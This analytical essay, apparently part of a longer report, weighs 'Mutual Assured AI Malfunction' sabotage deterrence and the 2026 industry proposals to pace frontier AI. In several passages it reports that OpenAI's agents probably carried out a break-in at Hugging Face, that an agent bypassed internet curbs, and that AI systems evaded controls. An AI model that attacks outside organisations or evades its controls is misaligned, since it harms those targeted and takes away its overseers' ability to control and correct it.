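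These examples show that vague threats can work, but a country loses nothing by staying well clear of attacking a power grid. AI companies, by contrast, approach automated research through ordinary commercial work, so stopping at a safe distance would mean giving up valuable products. By Anthropic's own estimate, the share of its research that Claude leads rose sharply during 2026. People still supervised that work, so it was not a recursion, but a rival would have struggled to decide at what share to act.

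### Whether sabotage does more than delay

A company whose training run goes wrong can return to a saved copy and try again. MIRI's Abecassis notes that even Stuxnet probably hit only 11% of the Iranian centrifuges it could have reached. In the tabletop exercises he had seen, American and Chinese players regularly sabotaged each other's AI projects, and both sides continued, but more slowly. He thinks a government that believed world domination was within reach would put up with delays.

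Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND, an American research institute, argued in a commentary that Hendrycks and Khoja quote that the threat gives a country little reason to stop. The country would lose its project whether it gave in or ignored the threat and was attacked.

The two-country game makes the problem clearer. Suppose a country races against a restrained rival that has a chance q of stopping it. If sabotage simply returns both countries to tool AI, the racer gets 6 points, the same as if it had never tried. When the risk of catastrophe, p, is below 3.6%, it therefore gains by trying unless sabotage is certain to work. Now suppose that a failed attempt costs it a further k points, through wasted investment or wider retaliation. Sabotage deters it if

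q > (4 − 110p)/(4 − 110p + k).

When p is 1%, the rival needs a 74% chance of success if k is 1 and a 59% chance if k is 2. Punishment beyond the loss of the project therefore makes a large difference, but it also brings the two sides closer to war.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that sabotage is worthwhile even if the rival keeps going. The rival would have to divert money from research to defence. It might also choose safer methods if the heaviest threats applied only to the most dangerous ones. If it fortified its project and refused to talk, it would reveal its intentions to everyone.

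The threat of sabotage is more useful to a country that wants to hold back but faces a rival determined to race. If the country can sabotage its rival, the calculation is the same as for a superpower that joins the middle-power coalition. When p is 5%, it should hold back if sabotage has more than a 43% chance of success. This is MAIM's best contribution to answering the objection, though the calculation leaves out the risk of retaliation.

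Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman also apply game theory to the race in "The Manhattan Trap". According to the Washington Examiner's *Mutually assured malfunction and the new AI cold war*, they conclude that a race to superintelligence would threaten international stability even more than the nuclear arms race did. This supports the claim that racing is self-defeating, but it does not establish that sabotage would prevent the race.

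### If progress is too fast

MIRI and AI Frontiers both warn that recursive self-improvement might produce superintelligence within minutes to weeks, before anyone could react. Hendrycks and Khoja say that most projections give months to years, which would leave plenty of time for sabotage. If it were faster, governments could use inspections to enforce an earlier limit.

Even a recursion lasting months could leave rivals little time to act. If it made progress ten times as fast as usual, and a rival took three months to detect it and another month to decide how to respond, the project would already have made more than three years of ordinary progress. Delaney observes that very slow progress would cause a different problem for the theory, because the laggard could keep up and would have little reason to attack. MAIM works best if a recursion lasts long enough for rivals to notice but still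 gives the leader a decisive advantage.

### Escalation between nuclear powers

The most serious objection is that the victim might retaliate. *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* (Wildeford and Delaney, April 2025) points out that a 2018 American policy document raised the possibility of a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. Beijing might rather risk American domination than nuclear war. Hendrycks and Khoja use the same kind of American threat to show that vague lines can deter. If that threat protects the power grid, it may also protect data centres, which would make China's threat to sabotage them less believable.

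*Against racing to AGI* (2025), which is broadly sympathetic to restraint, warns that deterrence would become dangerously unstable if AI projects became very resistant to cyberattacks and other sabotage, because only the threat of missiles would remain. Companies have good reasons to improve their security, including the risk of theft by criminals, so the options short of missile strikes may gradually disappear.

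The race could also worsen existing disputes. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that the race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to turn into war. Taiwan's chip factories add to the danger, because blockading the island would be one way to slow American AI development.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a bid for total dominance is the real aggression, and that threatening to stop it is self-defence. They add that an escalation ladder known to both sides gives them time to back down. But they concede that a country with a weak AI industry, such as Russia, might prefer preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals or stealing their models.

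The historical support for Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) is limited. Proponents compare it to American action against Iran, which had no nuclear weapons. "Superintelligence Strategy" mentions that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. It never did, even though China had no bomb until 1964, so the case shows that governments can be tempted to attack and still decide against it.

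In the two-country game, a fairly small risk of war can cancel the benefit of sabotage. Suppose sabotage carries a 3% chance of a war as bad as the AI catastrophe. With p at 5%, the success rate needed to make sabotage better than joining the race rises from 43% to 70%. If the chance of war is above about 6%, even sabotage that was certain to work would be worse than joining the race.

### The comparison with mutual assured destruction

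Wildeford and Delaney list seven features that made nuclear deterrence work and find that most of them are missing or doubtful for AI. A nuclear attack is unmistakable, and its victim can see it coming and knows who launched it. The victim's weapons would survive to strike back and would almost certainly reach their targets. The weapons do not launch themselves, and both sides understand all this. With AI, a government may not know how advanced a rival's systems are, who damaged its own data centre or whether a counterattack would work.

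Hendrycks and Khoja consider the comparison unfair. Unlike MAD, which threatens retaliation after an attack, MAIM threatens to disable a project before it succeeds, so it doesn't need weapons that survive a first strike or proof of who was responsible. They also argue that MAD has lasted even though its assumptions never fully held, and that MAIM would only have to last some years, until governments had something more stable.

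The reply is right about the logic of MAIM, but it makes the nuclear comparison much less reassuring. A nuclear power that does nothing is fairly safe because its enemy gains nothing by attacking it, but under MAIM a rival may misread an inactive state's intentions and sabotage it.

### What deterrence requires

For a threat to deter, the state making it must be able and willing to carry it out, and must have made clear what would provoke it. The other side also needs some assurance that it will be left alone if it complies. MIRI's Abecassis covers the first three requirements in a longer checklist. The table compares all four with what MAIM offers.

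| Condition | What MAIM offers | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | AI projects depend on large data centres and weakly protected software | Sabotage may only delay them |
| Credibility | A government that fears for its survival has a strong motive to act | It may fear nuclear war more |
| Clear communication | Talks, a known ladder, and autonomous AI research as the main red line | Companies approach the line gradually |
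| Assurance | Inspections could spare ordinary AI services, and states might later share the benefits of superintelligence | Rivals may sabotage a restrained state anyway |

Assurance is the condition the paper discusses least. A country that is behind in AI gains from damaging the leader's projects whether or not the leader is seeking dominance. If nobody can tell who caused the damage, the leader gets no reward for restraint and may as well race. Hendrycks and Khoja are right that MAIM can frighten a state even if nobody identifies the saboteur, but anonymous sabotage can't reassure a state that has complied. Delaney makes a similar point about open hostility, arguing that Washington would probably escalate if China attacked American projects while racing ahead with its own.

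RAND researchers have suggested other ways to prevent conflict. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* proposes mutual restraint, assurance and resilience as an alternative to threats of preventive war. Frelinger and Mueller's *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (2026) proposes making America's AI industry more resilient, to deter conflict without disrupting its technological progress. A state that can withstand a surprise attack has less need to attack first. But resilience conflicts with MAIM, which relies on each side's projects remaining easy to damage.

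A leading country could reject the standoff. Wildeford and Delaney describe a strategy in which the United States hardens its data centres, hides its progress and promises massive retaliation for any attack. They call this risky, but not obviously riskier than MAIM without good coordination. Hendrycks and Khoja think the defences would take too much time and money away from AI development. That may be true for a company watching its costs, but a government that expected to win permanent dominance might think the defences were worth the money.

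### From threats to a verified agreement

Hendrycks and Khoja present deterrence as a natural route to cooperation. Governments will not rush to build inspection systems out of goodwill, but if two rivals each fear that the other will sabotage their data centres by mistake, both have a reason to show that their projects are harmless. They could start with what their spies can see, then add inspections, and eventually agree on limits that each could enforce by disabling a project that broke them. *Superintelligence Strategy* also mentions joint off-switches.

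MIRI's Abecassis finds the first step circular. A government needs a line it can monitor before it can make a credible threat, but it is supposed to use the threat to get the inspections that make monitoring possible. It could avoid this problem by threatening something unrelated to dangerous AI, which he compares to blackmail. The step is probably less circular than he suggests, since satellites and spies already reveal something about large data centres, and a government could use that information to demand an explanation of a suspicious site. But a state that allowed inspections only under threat would have a strong incentive to mislead the inspectors.

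He would instead use deterrence to stop advanced AI much earlier, with red lines based on chip manufacturing or large concentrations of computing power. Rivals can see a chip factory much more easily than an automated researcher. This version would be far stricter than the restraint Hendrycks and colleagues want, and would give up some of the benefits of advanced AI that they try to preserve. It is close to MIRI's draft treaty, but relies on threats instead of a signed agreement.

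Without such early lines, a successful standoff may still let countries build AI with goals that nobody intended. MIRI accepts that a regime of threatened sabotage may be the default and would probably be safer than an arms race, but sabotage aimed at keeping rivals level does not make anyone's system safe.

In a multi-sovereign variant of MAIM, an international organisation would control the computing resources for AI, and both it and every participating country would hold significant means of deterrence. Smaller countries would then not have to trust the superpowers to restrain each other, or the organisation to restrain itself. But each additional country with the power to sabotage might misread the evidence. If each had a 2% chance of acting on a false alarm in a given year, the chance of at least one doing so would be about 4% with two countries and 18% with ten.

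### The record up to late 2026

Hendrycks and colleagues wrote in 2025 that MAIM already described the position of the AI superpowers. That April, MIRI's Abecassis asked why, apart from export controls, no threats or sabotage meant to stop AI progress were visible yet. Export controls withhold chips but do not damage any project. No confirmed case of such threats or sabotage seems to have become public by late 2026.

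Sabotage could have taken place in secret. Training runs also fail for ordinary reasons, as DeepSeek's reportedly did on Huawei's chips, so outsiders can learn little from a failure. But sabotage that nobody recognises can't deter anyone, and MAIM depends on each side knowing that the other is ready to act. Unless governments have issued threats in private, the standoff that Superintelligence Strategy describes has not yet begun.

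There are several possible reasons for the lack of public threats. China's models have stayed close enough behind America's that Beijing may expect to keep up. Delaney notes that influential people in China are more sceptical than their American counterparts that systems like today's will lead to superintelligence. Or governments may think it is too early for threats, in which case their behaviour in 2026 is weak evidence of how they would behave later.

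The July break-in at Hugging Face showed how hard it can be to interpret an attack. After Hugging Face disclosed it, OpenAI took four days to find that its own agents were probably responsible. If the victim had been a Chinese AI laboratory, Beijing could easily have mistaken the break-in for American sabotage.

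## The 2026 proposals to slow the leading AI companies

AI companies could also slow down on their own, without a treaty or the threat of sabotage. In 2026, many people who run or work for the leading companies asked for a slower pace to give safety work time to keep up. They would still build general, autonomous systems rather than stop at tool AI. They had to explain publicly what would happen if China, or a less careful company at home, did not slow down too.

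### Anthropic withdraws a promise

Anthropic released its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023 and describes it as the first of its kind. In February 2026 the company rewrote the policy around published safety roadmaps and risk reports, and dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (February 2026), Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

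A rule like Anthropic's applies the rivals objection to companies, since only a company well ahead of the others would ever have to stop. On 7 September 2026, Artificial Analysis, a firm that compares AI models, ranked Anthropic's and OpenAI's best models as equal. If both companies had followed Anthropic's rule that day, neither would have had to pause, however dangerous its models were. Competitors who will only stop together need someone to organise it, and the later proposals called for government to do this.

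### The employees' letter

On 28 July, a week after OpenAI disclosed its agents' part in the Hugging Face break-in, employees of the leading companies published a short statement called "Pacing the Frontier". Their main request, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*, was for the US government to back international work on the technology and institutions needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They also wrote that society "may need the option to buy time" to deal with new risks (quoted in Reece, 2026).

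The signers included Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Ilya Sutskever, according to Notebookcheck's *OpenAI and Anthropic staff ask Washington to slow AI down*. The programmer Willison later put their number at 1,324. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, by the newsletter writer thezvi, reports that OpenAI and Anthropic also endorsed the letter as companies.

The signers answered the objection by proposing an international effort and asking for the ability to slow down rather than a slowdown itself. Signing was easy because no company would give anything up until the tools for slowing down existed. The letter is therefore weak evidence that the companies would accept a slower pace.

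Dossier's *A Faction of AI Leaders Want to Outsource American Sovereignty* objected that nobody could check China's compliance, so an agreement would slow only the United States. It compared the idea to the Paris climate agreement, under which America promised early cuts while China's emissions could rise until about 2030. Dossier is right that governments cannot yet verify a limit on the pace of AI research. But the letter called for developing the means to do so, and the current lack of verification is not a reason to oppose that.

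### Amodei's three steps

Six weeks later, on 12 September, Amodei went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier* and asked for a slowdown. His reasons were that AI had begun to speed up its own development and that the agents that broke into Hugging Face had behaved like a "fanatically devoted collective". He feared that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

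He thought a pause would have made little sense in 2023, when researchers had no models suitable for studying how deception and cyberattacks arise. Current models can do both, so researchers can now study this behaviour. He argued that another year or two of that work could greatly reduce the danger. Companies would keep training models but take enough time to make them safe, and outsiders would confirm that they had.

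His plan has three steps:

1. **Embedded evaluators.** Each company gives outside experts the kind of access an employee has, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents. Bank supervisors sometimes work inside banks in a similar way. Anthropic committed itself to this step immediately.
2. **Coordination among democracies.** Companies agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* explains that they would need a waiver from antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors.
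3. **Global coordination.** Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, above all China. Amodei described four levels, from a ban on AI-assisted biological weapons to a full pause.

Amodei wants the law to restrain less cautious companies. In a passage quoted in The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel*, he called regulation of all American frontier companies the most effective method because it "covers even those who are unwilling to cooperate voluntarily". Laws take time, so he wanted companies to set voluntary standards in the meantime, with the evaluators checking them. The step Anthropic took alone makes a slowdown easier to check but does not oblige the company to slow down.

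Bauschard's *The Race to What?* (2026) reports Amodei's argument that democracies can slow down only by the amount of their lead over projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party. If they slowed any further, he argued, China could pull ahead and use AI to dominate them militarily. He therefore wanted to make the lead "as large as possible", according to NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower*. Under his proposal, Washington would keep advanced chips from China, stop smuggling and prevent Chinese companies from training on the outputs of American models without permission.

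Bauschard agrees that America cannot simply stop while China continues, but sees a contradiction in the essay. Amodei warns that AI may escape its makers' control, yet he expects China's AI to serve the Chinese state obediently. Amodei does also say that Chinese projects would risk losing control. Bauschard adds that an overwhelming American lead could give Beijing a reason to attack Taiwan or disrupt American AI while it still can. The measures that Amodei hopes will gain time could therefore make the third step harder to reach.

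### How much time a lead can buy

Amodei's rule limits the delay from a slowdown to the length of the American lead. Suppose the lead is seven months, and American companies progress at half their former speed while Chinese companies continue as before. The lead then lasts 14 months, during which American AI makes seven months of ordinary progress, so the slowdown delays it by seven months. At three-quarters of the former speed, the lead lasts 28 months, but the delay is still seven months.

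ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*, an analysis from December 2026, cites Epoch AI's average estimate that Chinese AI is seven months behind American AI. It suggests adding about two months because American companies often delay releasing their best models. Even nine months is less than the "extra year or two" that Amodei wants, so by his own rule he needs a longer lead or China's cooperation.

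David Sacks, President Trump's former AI adviser, draws the opposite conclusion from a similar estimate. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* quotes him saying that America is six to nine months ahead, so "every month counts".

Both arguments assume that China would keep its pace if America slowed. A ChinaTalk writer doubts this, because Chinese companies save effort by following the leader. They copy American outputs and methods, and they can buy training data more cheaply once it is no longer new. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, estimates that the leading American laboratories have about 16 times as much compute as the Chinese ones, which should put them about 13 months ahead. It estimates that Chinese companies recover about 6.5 months of that lead by training on American models' outputs.

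If this is right, Chinese companies would lose some of their help when American companies slowed down. They could still catch up with existing models, but would need their own resources to overtake them. The usable lead might then be closer to 13 months than seven, which is just within Amodei's range. The ChinaTalk article concludes that restricting American companies' compute or their use of AI in research would reduce the lead but probably not eliminate it. The United States might therefore be able to regulate without an agreement.

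The estimate rests on little evidence about how much copying helps. If American companies prevent copying, their lead should grow, but Chinese progress will depend less on theirs, so an American slowdown will do less to slow China. Anthropic says early evidence suggests that its new defences have cut the data copiers can collect by 90–99%, though it expects copiers to find ways around them. Agents' actions are harder to hide than their reasoning, so a Chinese company can still learn from how an American model writes and tests software, the skill most useful for automating AI research.

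The ChinaTalk piece also considers making companies hold finished models for longer before release. This would deprive Chinese companies of new models to learn from, so it might preserve or widen the American lead. But the American companies would keep improving their AI in private, and the public would know less about their progress.

### Support and suspicion

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed that companies needed to pace frontier development and promised to admit evaluators on the same terms. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, wrote only "Dario is right". Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* points out that neither man endorsed the whole plan. According to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also expressed support.

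ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (September 2026) reports that Mark Zuckerberg implied an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary and cited Meta's own delay as an example. A company can delay a dangerous product by itself, but that does not help if a competitor sees no danger and releases a similar one.

Some critics distrust the companies' motives. Karpf (2026) agrees in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that commercial racing is dangerous but doubts that the industry should police itself. He notes that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public when its chief executive asked everyone to slow down. The American Conservative argues that costly rules would protect large companies from new ones. It also reports that Anthropic agreed to pay Accenture, a consulting firm, $1 billion over five years to act as an evaluator.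 An evaluator paid that much may hesitate to report a serious violation, and a Chinese official would have little reason to trust it. Public funding would make the evaluator freer to report violations but wouldn't give the Chinese official more reason to trust it.

### Washington's refusal and Beijing's complaint

President Trump rejected a slowdown within days, calling the effort a "SICK conspiracy" that could let China overtake the United States, according to The Korea Times' *Beijing bristles at AI executive's 'fearmongering' about China* (2026). His treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, had already said that America's biggest AI risk was China getting ahead, as Seth (2026) reports in *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*.

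China's foreign ministry objected to "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition". The state-run *Global Times* called Amodei's essay a Cold War playbook full of measures to contain China. The worries about AI that Chinese officials voiced in September were largely about foreign powers. The Korea Times reports that a senior security official accused "certain nations", meaning the United States, of using their advantage in AI to hold back other countries' innovation. Beijing saw Amodei's essay as asking China both to cooperate on safety and to accept permanent inferiority.

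On 29 September Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Its provisions cover internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board, according to the Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (September 2026). The accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it, though Trump called it "morally binding". It makes some progress on the problem of careless competitors by bringing in companies that had shown less interest in restraint, such as Meta. But it does not limit how fast anyone may improve AI, and no Chinese company signed.

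The United States and China agreed to talk. They had first met about AI in Geneva in May 2024, and that November their presidents affirmed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons, as Bill recalls in *US-China Strategic AI Dialogue (SAID) Proposal*. At a summit in Beijing in May 2026, the two governments discussed a protocol to keep criminals and terrorists from exploiting the most powerful models. In *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*, Lawder (2026) quotes Bessent as saying that Beijing wanted to talk because America was ahead.

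After Xi Jinping visited Washington in September, the White House announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue". Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (September 2026) reported that the next exchange was due by November. Beijing's statement of 26 September called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", according to The Express Tribune's *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation* (September 2026). This broader name would also suit talks about trade or access to technology, which may be closer to what Beijing wants. No result of the November exchange seems to have been made public by early December.

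An incident channel could prevent one of the dangers of deterrence by sabotage. If runaway American agents were attacking a foreign government's laboratory, that government could ask Washington what had happened. Neither side would have to slow its research to use the channel.

### From a slogan to a speed limit

In November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) set out five principles for American legislation. Companies would have to assess risks, submit to tests and audits, and accept embedded evaluators. The law would also set speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and would pace frontier AI development more generally. Amodei still considered a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

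His speed limit resembles the narrow version of ControlAI's ban, which forbids AI to improve itself without people. The speed would be hard to measure. Amodei had cited the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT), in which the United States and the Soviet Union capped their missiles, when discussing an agreement with China. The New Indian Express objects that missiles can be counted by satellite, but the rate at which an AI is improving itself can't be observed that way. Inspectors inside the laboratories could observe more, but only if both governments let them in.

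The researcher Nathan Lambert argues in ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk* that nobody can measure the frontier at all. But according to thezvi in *AI #196*, OpenAI published figures in November on how its models' perplexity had improved and proposed using that improvement to measure the pace of progress. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better. Companies already calculate it, but it describes pre-training, and much recent progress has come from reinforcement learning and from giving models longer to reason. A company could therefore keep its perplexity constant and still build much more capable agents.

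Anthropic's commercial strategy also works against a slower pace. Amodei says the company is best able to pull others towards better safety practices when it leads, but admits that "being ahead also accelerates the field". In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi replies that others will copy both the safety practices and the racing. If Anthropic's safety standards are still too low, the harm from racing may outweigh the good of its example.

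### What the companies' own pauses show

OpenAI and Anthropic stopped some of their work in 2026, after their systems attacked outside organisations or evaded controls. The table draws on the companies' announcements and on press reports.

| Company | What it stopped | How long |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning to prepare its latest models for release | Two weeks, announced on 18 August |
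| OpenAI | Its largest planned reinforcement-learning run | Until 28 August |
| Anthropic | Higher-risk reinforcement-learning environments | Several weeks, disclosed on 31 August |
| OpenAI | Other training, testing and running of its most capable models with tools | From late September, with no end date set |

Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (September 2026) describes the last and broadest of these pauses. OpenAI said it would resume training only when it was confident in its additional safeguards. It also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. thezvi reports that OpenAI had released the next version, Astra 6.2, by 26 November, so customers waited only weeks.

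There is little sign that OpenAI lost its position because of the August pauses. It began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, and four days later the model shared first place on Artificial Analysis's index with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. By 29 September, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 led the index. But Anthropic had launched that model on 22 September, before OpenAI's broader pause, so that pause cannot explain the change.

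Competitors did not stop when OpenAI did. Google announced its Gemini 4 Argon model on 30 September, and Anthropic released Claude Haiku 5.5 in early October, according to thezvi's *AI #189*. Anthropic's pause followed security failures in its own tests, and Meta's delay followed concerns about its own model. The only commitment a rival clearly matched was Anthropic's promise to admit evaluators.

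The pauses are evidence against the simplest version of the objection, that no company will ever stop while its rivals continue. OpenAI began its broadest pause only days after Anthropic launched a stronger model. OpenAI was behind at the time, and Anthropic's revised policy would not have required a company in that position to pause.

But OpenAI had private reasons to stop. Its agents had attacked other organisations, and another incident could have led to lawsuits, lost customers or stricter laws. A company asked to slow down because of a danger it has not yet experienced would feel much less pressure. The pauses also covered only some kinds of work, and outsiders mostly had to rely on the companies' own accounts of what had stopped.

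Rivals also could not respond much in a few weeks. Training and testing a leading model takes months, so the models they released in September and October mostly resulted from earlier decisions. A longer pause would give them time to hire the idle company's researchers, win its customers and raise money to overtake it. Two weeks is about a fifteenth of America's seven-month lead over China, while a two-year halt would be more than three times that lead. American companies would have to hold back long enough that China could overtake them to test the objection properly, and none has tried.
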